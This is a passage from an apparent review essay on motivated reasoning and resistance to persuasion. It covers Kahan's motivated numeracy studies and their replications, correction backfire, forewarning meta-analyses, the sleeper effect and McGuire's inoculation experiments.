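|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (75%) and in 107 of the 128 without one (84%), so the cities with bans did better. Most people compare the counts instead of the rates. They notice that 223 is larger than 107, or larger than the 75 cities with a ban where crime didn't rise, and conclude that bans increase crime. For other participants, the researchers swapped the column headings, so the same mistake led to the conclusion that bans reduce crime.

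Suppose a liberal who favours gun control and is good with numbers sees the table above. She dislikes the easy answer, so she looks again and works out the rates. A conservative with the same skills likes the easy answer and stops there. If the headings were swapped, they would do the opposite. People who can't work out the rates will often get the answer wrong whether or not they like the easy one, so their answers should depend less on their politics.

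The results fitted this prediction. Of all participants, 59% got the problem wrong. When the problem was about skin cream, people with better number skills did better, and politics made no difference. When it was about gun control, Kahan and colleagues found that people were more likely to answer correctly if the correct answer supported their side than if it contradicted it. The gap was 45 percentage points among those with high numeracy (seven out of nine on a test) and 25 points among those with low numeracy (three out of nine).

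The claim that number skills increase bias depends on the difference between those gaps, which is 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could be as small as 4 points.

Other teams mostly failed to replicate the effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful independent replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people read the data in a politically biased way, but not that numerate people did so more. A 2017 guest post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project disputed whether that study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters argued that such failures could come from small samples that didn't represent the American public.

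Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, after checking with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. They kept the original numbers and tested five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics (confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). Numeracy helped just as much when the right answer was unwelcome (a coefficient of 0.110) as when it was welcome (0.111). On gun control, the results tended towards the opposite of the original finding, as politics made a difference of 19 points among people with below-average number skills and 2 points among the rest, though the contrast could be due to chance.

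Even the general bias doesn't appear on every divisive topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Americans read similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs after new information with the beliefs they should have held under the rules of probability, and more analytical people came closer to that standard.

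### When honest disagreement looks like bias

Prior belief, rather than loyalty, may still explain a nine-point gap. Someone who already believes that gun bans reduce crime has a reason to check a table that seems to show the opposite, as she would recheck a bill that seemed too high. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, Kathrin Glüer-Pagin and Levi Spectre question whether the numeracy effect involves motivation at all.

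People can also disagree about the quality of a study without any bias. Suppose Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that bans reduce crime, and Ben thinks the chance is 20%. A new study finds that they do. Both think it equally likely that the study is sound, in which case it gets the answer right 90% of the time, or worthless, in which case it is right half the time. Anna expects a sound study to report a reduction with a probability of

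0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

For Ben, the figure is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. A worthless study would report a reduction half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the study is sound is

- for Anna, 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) = 60%
- for Ben, 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) = 34%.

Anna thinks the study is good and Ben thinks it is poor, though neither cares what the answer is. Both become more confident in its conclusion, Anna going from 80% to 90% and Ben from 20% to 37%.

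Many experiments can't rule this out. Researchers describe a study to everyone using the same method but different conclusions, then ask how good the study is. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand call this outcome switching in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), and argue that it often undermines claims about motives. The problem also affects a large meta-analysis that Ditto and colleagues defend in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019). The meta-analysis combined experiments in which liberals and conservatives judged nearly identical information that either supported or challenged their politics, and it found similar bias on both sides. Anna and Ben would count as biased in such an experiment.

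Asking people for their prior beliefs helps only partly, because a survey question captures only part of what someone believes. When Stagnaro and colleagues took prior beliefs into account, the effect of political identity fell from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, uses a standard model of belief to prove that for anyone with a motive, there could be an unmotivated person with different prior beliefs who would respond identically to every piece of information.

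The Cultural Cognition Project suggests testing people on new issues, where they have no prior beliefs to defend. This rules out the defense of prior beliefs as an explanation, but people may still sincerely treat their party's position as evidence about a policy they don't know.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, separated motives from prior beliefs by sending people messages from which an unbiased person could learn nothing about the source. He asked roughly 1,000 Americans questions with numerical answers, for example about refugees and violent crime. For each question, they gave a figure that they thought was equally likely to be above or below the truth. They then received a message saying that the truth was higher or lower than their figure. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they had to estimate which.

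Since each person thought "higher" and "lower" equally likely, both sources had an even chance of sending either message. If p is the chance that the source was the truthful one, then after either message

P(truthful source) = (p × ½) / (p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½) = p.

In Thaler's experiment, participants thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it favoured their party's view than when it didn't, although the message should not have affected their judgement, whatever they believed beforehand. The effect was statistically significant for eight of the nine political topics, and Thaler found it again a year later with new participants. People also trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true ones that corrected them.

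This is the best evidence that motives matter in themselves. Its weakness is that people don't read news from sources they know to be either always right or always wrong.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, varied the order in which people saw ordinary political information. A rational person who learns two things should end up with the same opinion whichever came first. But if party loyalty distorts how people read arguments, a party's endorsement should have more effect when they see it before the arguments, because it can then influence how they read them.

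In Little and Nunnari's first experiment, people read about real American ballot proposals, with endorsements from one party or the other. An endorsement from their own party changed participants' voting intentions more than twice as much as an argument in favour did. Participants also found arguments more persuasive when they matched the endorsement. Many researchers would take this as a sign of bias, but it made no difference whether participants saw the endorsement or the argument first. Little and Nunnari conclude that partisan bias in reading evidence is less common than most people think.

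Little and Nunnari's proposals are a weak test of Kahan's theory, however. Each had supporters and opponents in both parties, so few voters would have seen them as signs of party loyalty. Thaler's topics, by contrast, included climate change and gun laws.

In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposal were about 7 points more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When people knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12 points. Having to defend a position seems to change how people read the evidence, which may matter more for activists and politicians than for most voters.

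### Whether corrections backfire

Correcting a falsehood might make people believe it more if accepting the correction means siding against their group. In 2005, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler corrected the claim that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq, and conservatives who read the correction became more convinced that the claim was true. When they tried again in 2006, conservatives accepted the correction. According to *Processing political misinformation*, Nyhan and Reifler thought the war had become less important to conservatives by then. That would fit Kahan's theory, but any later failure to find the effect could be explained the same way unless researchers measure in advance how much a belief matters to people.

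Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later looked for backfire across many issues and did not find it. In both experiments in *Processing political misinformation*, people believed false claims less after reading an explanation than they had before. In the fact-checking experiment that Nyhan and Porter ran with colleagues in 2016, Trump's supporters also became more accurate about crime.

Small studies can show backfire by chance. Suppose a correction reduces belief in a falsehood by d = 0.2, and a researcher tests it on 60 conservatives, half of whom read it. The standard error is 2/√60 = 0.26, so the study will show an increase in belief 22% of the time. If the researcher measures belief with a single question and half of the variation in the answers is noise, the measured effect shrinks to 0.14 and the chance of showing an increase rises to 29%. Few of these results would be statistically significant,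 but a researcher who compares several groups on several claims has many chances to find one that is.

A correction has to repeat the falsehood, so people may later remember the claim but forget that it was false. This familiarity backfire doesn't require any threat to identity. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration was in an unpublished manuscript about a leaflet that set myths about the flu vaccine beside the facts. After half an hour, people misremembered many of the myths as facts. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports an attempt to reproduce a later result of this kind, using several questions for each belief and testing people again after a week. It found neither a familiarity backfire nor one driven by fear.

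Researchers still study when backfire might occur. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, from June 2026, calls it a "hypothesized phenomenon". The possibility of backfire gives fact-checkers little reason to stay silent.

### Making unwelcome evidence less threatening

If people resist evidence because it threatens their place in a group or their view of themselves, a persuader could try to reduce the threat. One method is self-affirmation. The idea is that people need to feel they are good and competent overall, so being wrong about gun control is less threatening to someone who has just thought about her kindness as a friend.

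In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to write about a value that matters to them or one that matters little. Both groups then read the same unwelcome message. The value should be unrelated to the message, because otherwise the writing may supply arguments of its own. A careful researcher would also include a version of the message with weak evidence. If affirming a value makes people more open-minded, it should increase agreement more when the evidence is strong, but if it only makes them agreeable, it should increase agreement with both versions.

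Affirmation can work only to the extent that identity is the problem. On the tables that Stagnaro and colleagues used, even an affirmation that removed all political bias could raise correct answers to problems with unwelcome answers by at most about 9 points. If half of the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers comes from people working harder when the right answer is welcome, the gain would be closer to 4.5 points, and an experiment would need nearly 4,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Affirmation also shouldn't change the mind of someone like Ben, who doubts the study because of what he already believes about crime.

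Moral reframing instead changes the message, promoting the same policy by appealing to values the audience already holds. A campaigner who wants conservatives to support cleaning up a river might describe it as defiled rather than list the people the pollution harms. Druckman describes work by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer in which messages about purity and sanctity made conservatives more supportive of environmental laws. In another experiment he describes, Bayes and colleagues gave Republicans a goal, such as being accurate or upholding their values, and then showed them a message about climate change. The Republicans were more likely to accept that climate change is happening when the message suited their goal, such as scientific information for those who wanted to be accurate or a moral message for those thinking about their values.

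These results show that the choice of argument matters, but not that it works by reducing a threat. Conservatives may find purity a better reason than harm. To show that matching the argument to the audience matters, researchers have to test both frames on both liberals and conservatives. By the formula used earlier for threat and efficacy, they would need about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting a matching effect of d = 0.2. The effect could easily be smaller. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, the average effect of cultural tailoring, a related technique, was below 0.2.

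The persuader can also keep the argument and change who makes it. *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning* (Carpenter and Cruz, 2026) reports two experiments. In the first, Americans were asked how willing they were to promote a tax on meat to their friends and family. About two weeks later, 651 of them read a case for the tax from an organisation described as conservative, liberal or bipartisan. People who felt more at one with the organisation became more willing to promote the tax (r = 0.36).

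Carpenter and Cruz think a message from "one of us" seems less like an attack. But they measured the sense of oneness after people had read the message, and it correlated with how willing people had been to promote the tax two weeks earlier (r = 0.48). Some participants probably felt close to the organisation because they already agreed with it. If a shared identity worked by removing a threat, it should help most with people whose politics are central to their self-image, but it didn't do so consistently across the two experiments.

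## Warning people that someone will try to persuade them

Party loyalty can make people resist evidence they should accept, but they are right to resist someone who frightens or flatters them for selfish reasons. The simplest way to help them is to warn them that someone will try to persuade them, which psychologists call forewarning. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the experiments on forewarning and found that people who had been warned were less persuaded than people who hadn't, by about d = 0.4, although the message still moved them a little. Warnings seem to work best when people care about the subject and can think about it without distraction.

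### What the warning tells people

A school might tell parents that the speaker at Thursday's meeting will argue for replacing textbooks with tablets. This is a warning of topic and position. A mother who dislikes the idea can spend the time until Thursday thinking of reasons against it. (If the school also gave her the speaker's arguments and refuted them, that would be inoculation.)

The school could instead say only that the speaker wants to change parents' minds, which is a warning of persuasive intent. Because this warning doesn't name the topic, it doesn't help a parent prepare counterarguments, but she may arrive suspicious, or annoyed that someone wants to change her mind.

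If that is how the two warnings work, a warning of topic and position should need some time to take effect, and a warning of intent should not. In 1965, Jonathan Freedman and David Sears tested the effect of a delay with high-school students, who heard a talk in favour of limiting teenage driving either straight after the warning or several minutes later. By Wood and Quinn's calculation, students who heard it at once ended up 0.16 standard deviations closer to the speaker's view than students who heard no talk, and those who waited ended up 0.09 closer. The difference is in the expected direction but tiny. The students filled in a short questionnaire while they waited, which may have kept them from preparing.

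Wood and Quinn combined this experiment with two others that varied the delay. All three used topics that mattered to the audience, such as bus fares or a new exam for final-year students. On average, a delay of 2 to 10 minutes increased resistance by d = 0.34 (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.53). Across the wider set of experiments, where most topics mattered less to people, a delay didn't reliably increase resistance, apparently because it helps only people who want to use the extra time.

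In two experiments from 1977, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo warned students of a speaker's topic and position, then had them write down their thoughts to make sure they used the time before the message. These students ended up further from the speaker's view than students who had received neither the warning nor the message (d = −0.74 and −0.75). But few people write down their thoughts before a sales call, so an ordinary warning probably has a weaker effect.

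In 1979, Petty and Cacioppo tested a warning of persuasive intent on students who heard arguments for a change in university policy. The warning greatly reduced persuasion when the change was due soon (d = −1.32) but had little effect when it was years away (d = −0.17). Each group that faced the change soon had only about 20 people, so the difference between the two effects could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.0.

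### How much a warning reduces persuasion

In 17 experiments, researchers gave some people a warning and a message, gave others only the message, and then measured both groups' attitudes. In the table, a negative number means the warning made people more resistant.

| Experiments | Number | Mean d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.28 |
| Warning of intent only | 5 | −0.45 | −0.64 to −0.26 |
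| Warning of topic and position only | 7 | −0.42 | −0.58 to −0.26 |
| Warning of all three | 3 | −0.39 | −0.61 to −0.17 |
| Subject matters to the audience | 6 | −0.92 | −1.22 to −0.63 |
| Subject matters little | 6 | −0.01 | −0.25 to 0.23 |
| Distraction between warning and message | 3 | 0.20 | −0.11 to 0.50 |

Warned people were less persuaded in 14 of the 17 experiments, and William Benoit's earlier review of 12 studies found almost the same average effect (r = 0.18, or a d of about 0.37). But the experiments differ more than chance would explain. Based on the figures Wood and Quinn report, the true effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.35, so if they follow a bell curve, a warning would make people easier to persuade in about one case in ten.

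However, people who are warned are still partly persuaded. In seven experiments, people who received both a warning and the message ended up closer to the speaker's view than people who received neither, by d = 0.21. Adding the average reduction from warnings, 0.38, suggests that the message alone would have moved people by 0.59, and that the warning removed about two-thirds of this. This is only a rough estimate because the two averages come from partly different experiments. In a 1986 experiment by Fukada that included both comparisons, the warning removed about two-fifths of the message's effect.

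The difference between topics that matter to people and topics that don't is the largest in the table, but it depends heavily on two experiments by Chen and colleagues. They found effects of −2.31 and −2.70 on a topic that mattered to students, with 10 and 20 warned people. Without them, the average effect for such topics shrinks to about −0.6. One of the other four experiments found more resistance on the topic that mattered less. And when Wood and Quinn compared experiments that hadn't varied the topic's importance, those on important topics found only slightly more resistance (−0.37 against −0.23), a gap that could be due to chance. Warnings probably work better when people care about the topic, but nobody knows how much better.

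This limits how useful warnings are. People who care about a subject often already have their own arguments, but someone reading about a vitamin supplement or an obscure tax rule may have none, and a warning may not motivate her to look for any.

Distraction seems to remove the effect. In the three experiments in the table's last row, people did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and the warning no longer made them resist. Wood and Quinn conclude that warned people resist by thinking of objections. A notice may therefore do very little if people see it while they are busy with something else.

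Ideally, a warning would help people reject bad arguments without making them reject good ones. Wood and Quinn checked whether the effect of a warning depended on how strong the message's arguments were, and found no significant difference. With 17 experiments they could easily have missed a real difference, but nothing in their review suggests that warnings make people more discerning.

There is also almost no evidence on how long the resistance lasts. Every warning came within 15 minutes of the message, and researchers usually measured attitudes soon afterwards. One set of experiments followed people up after two weeks, but Wood and Quinn left those results out because they had no similar results to combine them with.

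### Agreeing before the message arrives

Some researchers asked people for their opinion after the warning but before the message. In 20 such experiments, people had on average already moved towards the speaker's position (d = 0.37, confidence interval 0.28 to 0.46).

In 1965, William McGuire and Susan Millman proposed an explanation for why people may shift toward a speaker's view before hearing the speech. Suppose a man learns that he is about to hear a brilliant speaker who disagrees with him. He expects to be persuaded and dreads feeling gullible. If he moves halfway toward the speaker's view beforehand, he can later tell himself that he agreed all along.

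As this predicts, people moved most when they expected to lose the argument. The shift averaged 0.71 when the speaker was an expert and was near zero when the speaker was another student or someone similar (−0.04, from only three experiments). It was 0.88 when people heard that earlier audiences had found the message convincing. On subjects that mattered to them, people moved away from the speaker instead (−0.31, also from three experiments).

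Robert Cialdini and colleagues thought people moved to the middle of the scale to look reasonable in front of others. The messages all argued against what the audience believed, so moving to the middle also brought people closer to the speaker's view. But a warning that named only the topic should then have moved them too, and in three experiments it didn't (0.11, indistinguishable from zero). People who expected to give their final opinion privately on a questionnaire also moved more than those who expected to discuss it. Cialdini's explanation may still hold when people are about to discuss an unimportant subject with an opponent. In two experiments, people in that situation moved by 0.87, compared with 0.29 when they expected to answer privately.

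Another possibility is that people were just being sensible. If an expert is about to argue that a treatment is useless, her view is some evidence that it is. But in two experiments, people who learned of a similar message they weren't going to hear didn't significantly change their opinions.

McGuire and Millman also predicted little shift on factual questions, where people can regard changing their minds as open-mindedness, but the shift was larger on these (0.78) than on matters of preference (0.30). This doesn't refute their theory, because experiments on factual questions also tended to use expert speakers, which may explain the larger shift. Wood and Quinn favour the theory, but few of the experiments had measured people's motives, so they inferred the fear of looking gullible from the pattern of results.

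After researchers announced that the message had been cancelled, warned people's opinions were again about the same as everyone else's (0.08, from seven experiments). But in two experiments by Hass and Mann that used expert speakers, about half of the original shift seems to have remained.

Early agreement didn't make people easier to persuade once the message arrived. McGuire and Millman's participants moved 0.24 towards the speaker after the warning, but after reading the message they agreed with it exactly as much as people who hadn't been warned. In the experiments that measured attitudes after the message, it also made no difference whether the warning described the speaker as an expert or the message as highly persuasive.

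Quinn and Wood (2004), in *Forewarnings of Influence Appeals*, turned these findings into advice on how to write a warning. It should say which of the person's views is under threat and encourage her to think about the particular issue and what would follow if she were persuaded. It should reach her when she isn't distracted. It should not suggest that she is gullible, because she may then agree before hearing the message to save face. The evidence for this last point comes from opinions measured before the message, so the advice matters most when the persuader can get an early commitment, such as a deposit before the sales presentation.

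### Suspicion and reactance

A warning of intent might work by making people suspicious or angry, and each possibility has its own theory. According to the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994, people learn over their lives what persuaders want and how they try to get it. They combine this knowledge with what they know about the subject and the particular persuader. Recognising a tactic changes what it means to them. A shopper may enjoy a saleswoman's compliment until she notices that every customer gets one, and then hear it as part of the sales pitch. The shopper may still buy the dress because she thinks compliments are a fair way to sell clothes, or because she likes it anyway.

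Reactance theory, which Jack Brehm set out in 1966, assumes that people want to choose for themselves. When someone threatens a freedom that people believe they have, they want to restore it, and the most direct way is to do the opposite of what that person wants. A teenager whose father forbids her to see her boyfriend may like the boyfriend more because of it, even if she finds no fault in her father's reasons.

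James Dillard and Lijiang Shen later proposed measuring reactance as a combination of anger and negative thoughts about the message. This makes reactance easier to detect but harder to distinguish from suspicion, since a shopper who recognizes a compliment as a sales tactic also has negative thoughts. Anger is a better sign of reactance, but it isn't conclusive. Turner and colleagues' shame advertisement, for example, provoked both anger and suspicion, and either could have led to the other.

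Advertising labels are a useful way to test the persuasion knowledge model against reactance theory because they reveal a motive without pressuring anyone. Suppose a travel blogger praises a hotel under the label "paid partnership". The persuasion knowledge model predicts that readers will take the praise less seriously once they notice the label. Reactance theory predicts little effect, because the label doesn't tell anyone what to do. With "Book tonight or regret it", reactance theory should predict resistance and the persuasion knowledge model little effect, because the line strongly pressures readers but reveals nothing they didn't know.

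Sophie Boerman and colleagues' experiments on sponsored television programmes fit the first theory better. Viewers who realised they were watching advertising became more critical and liked the brand less, but the label had to stay on screen long enough for them to realise it. Notices on chatbots may have the same problem. The results don't show that the critical viewers were being defensive, because even an unbiased viewer has good reason to trust paid praise less.

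Wood and Quinn doubted that reactance explains much of the effect of forewarning, because warnings of intent should threaten people's freedom most but worked no better than warnings of topic and position (−0.45 against −0.42). Distraction also removed the effect, but people who simply resent being pushed shouldn't need time to think before resisting.

But the three distraction experiments in the table all used warnings of topic and position, whose effect should depend on preparation, so they aren't evidence about warnings of intent. In three more experiments, people answered a short questionnaire after the warning and then waited a few minutes for the message. Two used only warnings of topic and position, and their participants showed no resistance. The third, by Glen Hass and Kathleen Grady, also used warnings of intent, and its participants were strongly resistant (−0.76, interval −1.31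 to −0.20). Hass and Grady thought that a warning of intent makes people resistant whatever the topic turns out to be. One experiment with 60 people can't establish that, but the two kinds of warning may produce similar amounts of resistance in different ways.

### Why people think the warning is for someone else

A general warning that advertisers mislead people won't help someone who thinks it applies only to others. Psychologists call this belief the illusion of invulnerability. Cohen's students similarly underestimated their party's influence on them.

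In 2002, Brad Sagarin and colleagues reported that people resisted deceptive advertisements better after being shown that they had been fooled themselves. A bank could apply this by sending its customers a harmless imitation of a fraudulent email and telling those who clicked on the link that they had fallen for it, an experience that a leaflet about fraud can't give them.

This seems to conflict with Quinn and Wood's advice not to make people feel gullible. The difference may be in how people can protect their pride. Someone waiting to hear an unbeatable speaker can do so only by agreeing early, while someone who has just clicked on a false link can also do so by spotting the next one. This is a guess, since no experiment in Wood and Quinn's review compares the two situations.

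People may respond to a tactic even when they know it is aimed at them. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta showed this for flattery in 2010. A clothes shop might send out a leaflet praising the reader's excellent taste. The shop has never met her, and she knows it wants her money, so she can correct for the flattery if someone asks what she thinks of the shop. But Chan and Sengupta found that flattery still works when people recognise it. They argue that people keep their first, favourable reaction alongside the more critical opinion they form when they think about it.

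This is a problem for any defence that relies on recognising an attempt to persuade. A warning can give the reader a reason to discount the compliment, but it only helps if she remembers that reason when she next walks past the shop.

### When the discrediting comes afterwards

People often read a message before they learn that they shouldn't trust it. For example, a woman reads that a politician took bribes, then notices that the story comes from his opponent's campaign. She discounts it, but a month later she may remember the accusation, forget its source, and find it more convincing than she did at first. Psychologists call this delayed increase in persuasion the sleeper effect, and they call the information that made her doubt the story a discounting cue.

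Carl Hovland and colleagues first reported the effect in 1949. During the Second World War, they showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and found that it had changed the soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland thought the soldiers had forgotten where the message came from. But in later experiments people could still name an untrustworthy source when asked, so he and Walter Weiss suggested that the message and its source become separated in memory. The woman might remember the campaign's involvement if someone asked her, but it no longer comes to mind when she thinks of the politician. Albarracín and colleagues (2017) note that the effect can occur only if the message was strong to begin with.

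The sleeper effect proved hard to reproduce, and some reviewers wanted to abandon the idea. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 sets of results to see whether and when it occurs. The groups that received a discounting cue averaged only 27 people, so most of the individual studies had little chance of detecting a small effect.

They distinguish two versions of it. In an absolute sleeper effect, people who received a discredited message come to agree with it more over time, and people who received no message don't change in the same way. In a relative one, the discredited message only holds up better than a trusted message does. The average changes over time were:

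- trusted message: −0.21
- discredited message: 0.08
- no message: 0.08

The discredited message gained no more than people's opinions would have shifted anyway, so the average effect was only relative to the trusted message. That still matters to anyone who issues warnings, because the discounting cue's effect is the gap in persuasion between a trusted and a discredited message. The gap shrank by 0.21 + 0.08 = 0.29, mostly because the trusted message became less persuasive, which the cue couldn't have prevented.

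Timing helps to explain why some experiments found an absolute effect and others didn't. Kumkale and Albarracín found that agreement with a discredited message rose more when the cue came after it. Counting each result they list equally, agreement rose by 0.14 on average in the 28 cases with the cue after the message, and fell by 0.03 in the 38 with the cue before it. Those cases differ in other ways too, so experiments that tried both positions are more informative:

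| Experiment | Cue before the message | Cue after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Pratkanis, experiment 7 | 0.15 and −0.15 | 0.26 |
| Pratkanis, experiments 10 and 11 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Pratkanis, experiment 17 | −0.08 | 0.23 and 0.30 |
| Kumkale | −0.45 | 0.47 |
| Weber | −0.68 | −1.07 |

Where a cell has two figures, they come from different versions of the message or its timing. Three of the five rows support the idea that a late cue wears off. Weber's experiment suggests the opposite, but it was small.

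A reader who knows from the start that a story comes from a rival campaign can doubt each claim as she reads it. If she finds out at the end, she has already taken the claims in and can only doubt them afterwards. According to *The continued influence effect and situation models*, a reader who learns the source early makes its credibility part of her mental picture of events, while one who learns it late stores its credibility separately, and the link decays. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) proposed instead that the message and the information about its source act like two opposing messages, and that the one that comes first lasts longer.

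Researchers could reliably produce the sleeper effect only when people noted the important arguments, received the cue after the message and then immediately rated how trustworthy the source was. Few people read the news that way, so the effect may be less common outside the laboratory. The cue also has to be strong enough to make the message less persuasive at first, because otherwise there is little lost persuasion to recover.

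Kumkale and Albarracín also found a larger rise among people who were more able or motivated to think about the message. According to Wood and Quinn, an advance warning protects these same people best. Careful readers who expect a persuasion attempt look for objections, but those who don't expect one focus on understanding the arguments, which they then remember longer than the warning.

Labels on false news stories have the same problem. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) applied the sleeper effect to these labels and found that they helped briefly, but partisan bias returned with time. A reader may also see the story again without its label, for instance when a friend sends it to her.

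Repeating the warning may help. In a 1953 experiment, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some people of an untrustworthy speaker just before measuring their opinions a second time. Agreement with him fell by 0.21 in that group and rose by 0.11 among people who got no reminder. Neither change is statistically reliable on its own, but the pattern is consistent with people still knowing why they had doubted him and not thinking of it without a reminder.

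## Inoculation with weakened counterarguments

People who are warned still have to think of their own counterarguments, and they may have none, even when they are sure of the belief under attack. Around 1960 the psychologist William McGuire noticed that some of the beliefs Americans held most confidently were also easy to overturn. Nearly all the students he asked agreed that people should brush their teeth after every meal. But they had never heard anyone dispute it and so had never had to defend it, and a page of arguments against it could shake their belief. McGuire called such beliefs cultural truisms. He compared the people who held them to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who looks healthy but has no resistance to infection.

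His remedy was to inoculate them by mentioning a few objections to the belief and refuting each one. In later experiments, people who read such a message resisted a real attack better than people who read nothing (d ≈ 0.42) or only arguments for their belief (d ≈ 0.22). There is much less evidence about why it works.

### The experiments on health beliefs

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested several defences on 168 students. He told them he was developing a test of analytical thinking, and had them underline the key clause in each paragraph so that they wouldn't suspect he was trying to persuade them.

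One of the four beliefs was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. Some students read arguments for it, for instance that check-ups catch illnesses early. Others read a refutation of two objections: that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities and that they would interfere with specialisation among doctors. The students then read a 600-word attack claiming that modern research had begun to cast doubt on the belief. For some, it developed the two objections they had just seen refuted. For others, it raised new ones, such as that people would put off seeing a doctor about their symptoms until the next check-up. Afterwards, the students rated their agreement with the belief from 1 (definitely disagree) to 15 (definitely agree).

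The table also includes two other experiments by McGuire, one with his colleague Demetrios Papageorgis. The figures for both come from Vinson's (1978) master's thesis, *Resistance to Persuasion*, which reviews McGuire's work.

| What students read | Attack two days later (with Papageorgis) | Attack at once (168 students) | Attack at once (another experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence and no attack | 12.62 | 12.44 | 12.54 |
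| Attack only | 6.64 | 9.94 | 10.47 |
| Supporting arguments, then attack | 7.39 | 10.54 | 10.32 |
| Refutation of other objections, then attack | | 9.96 | 11.10 |
| Refutation of the same objections, then attack | about 10.3 | 12.16 | about 11.7 |

Refuting the same objections in advance prevented about 60% of the damage in the first and last experiments and 89% in the middle one. Supporting arguments prevented at most 24%, though they raised belief more than refutation did when no attack followed. A campaigner who checks only whether readers of her leaflet agree with her could therefore choose the version that protects them less against later attacks.

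The results differ on whether refuting some objections protects people against others. It prevented none of the damage in the middle experiment and 30% of it in the last. In a further experiment that Vinson describes, the attack came a week after the defence and reduced belief from 13.23 to 5.73 in students who had read no defence. Students who had seen other objections refuted ended up at 8.70, which was not reliably different from the result for those who had seen refutations of the objections used in the attack.

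McGuire thought the delay explained this. He reasoned that refuting any objection shows people that their belief is open to attack, so they look for arguments to support it, which takes time. He tested this in 1962 by varying the delay. The protection from supporting arguments disappeared within two days. Refuting the same objections still protected people after two days but less so after a week. Refuting other objections gave more protection after two days than it did immediately, as he had predicted.

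McGuire found that a refutation worked just as well after an attack as before it, although the medical analogy suggests that it needs to come first. Students who read the attack and then a refutation of it ended up at 12.31, compared with 12.16 in the opposite order. They read everything in one session, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the refutation came weeks after the attack.

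### Threat and practice

According to McGuire's theory, inoculation works in two steps. First, people feel threatened because they realise that someone could challenge a belief they had thought was safe. This then motivates them to practise arguing against the challenge and collect material for their arguments.

McGuire and Papageorgis tested the first step by adding a warning of the coming attack to each type of defence. After the attack, students who had received the warning averaged 11.67 and the others 10.93. The whole improvement came from students who had read only supporting arguments. This fits the theory, because people who read a refutation already learn that their belief is open to attack, while supporting arguments seem to state the obvious until readers have a reason to want them. Combining supporting arguments with a refutation had a similar effect. When the attack raised new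 objections, students who had read both averaged about 11.25, compared with 9.96 for those who had read only the refutation.

These experiments varied the threat but did not measure how people felt. Later researchers have mostly asked people to rate how threatening they would find an attack on their opinion. These ratings may measure anxiety more than the wish to defend a belief, since a confident debater might feel little anxiety but still want strongly to defend the belief.

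To measure the second step, researchers ask people to write down arguments against the attack, then count them and judge their quality. McGuire's early results were weak. Inoculated students listed slightly more arguments, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Their arguments averaged 3.19 on a five-point quality scale, compared with 3.01 for students who had read only the attack. The judges were schoolteachers with no training in the task. The groups differed more clearly in how credible they found the attack, rating it 53.69 out of 70 without a defence and 45.20 after reading a refutation of the same objections. The refutation may therefore have protected students mainly by making the attack look weak, whether or not they thought of their own replies.

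In McGuire and Papageorgis's experiment, students gained more from reading a refutation than from writing their own, averaging 11.3 after the attack compared with about 9.3. If practice were what helps, writing should have helped more. But writing worked better than reading when the attack raised new objections. McGuire attributed this to writers having to go on looking for material, while readers already had answers to the objections they had seen.

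People can also resist a message without arguing against it, so counting their counterarguments doesn't capture all of their resistance. They might remind themselves why they hold the belief, dismiss the author, get annoyed or insist that nothing will change their mind.

### How much protection it gives

John Banas and Stephen Rains published the main meta-analysis of inoculation in 2010. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) reports their averages as f, which is half of d when there are two groups. After conversion to d, the average increase in resistance from inoculation was 0.42 compared with no treatment (confidence interval 0.38 to 0.48) and 0.22 compared with supporting arguments (0.12 to 0.32).

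The first figure is close to the 0.38 that Wood and Quinn found for a simple one-sentence forewarning. But the forewarning experiments tested people within minutes, while inoculation researchers often wait days. The second figure is the better test of the theory, because reading 600 words about almost any aspect of a subject might help people resist, but only about half of the studies made the comparison it is based on. Neither average includes McGuire's experiments, because he reported too few statistics.

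Banas and Rains also tested several of the theory's predictions, with little success:

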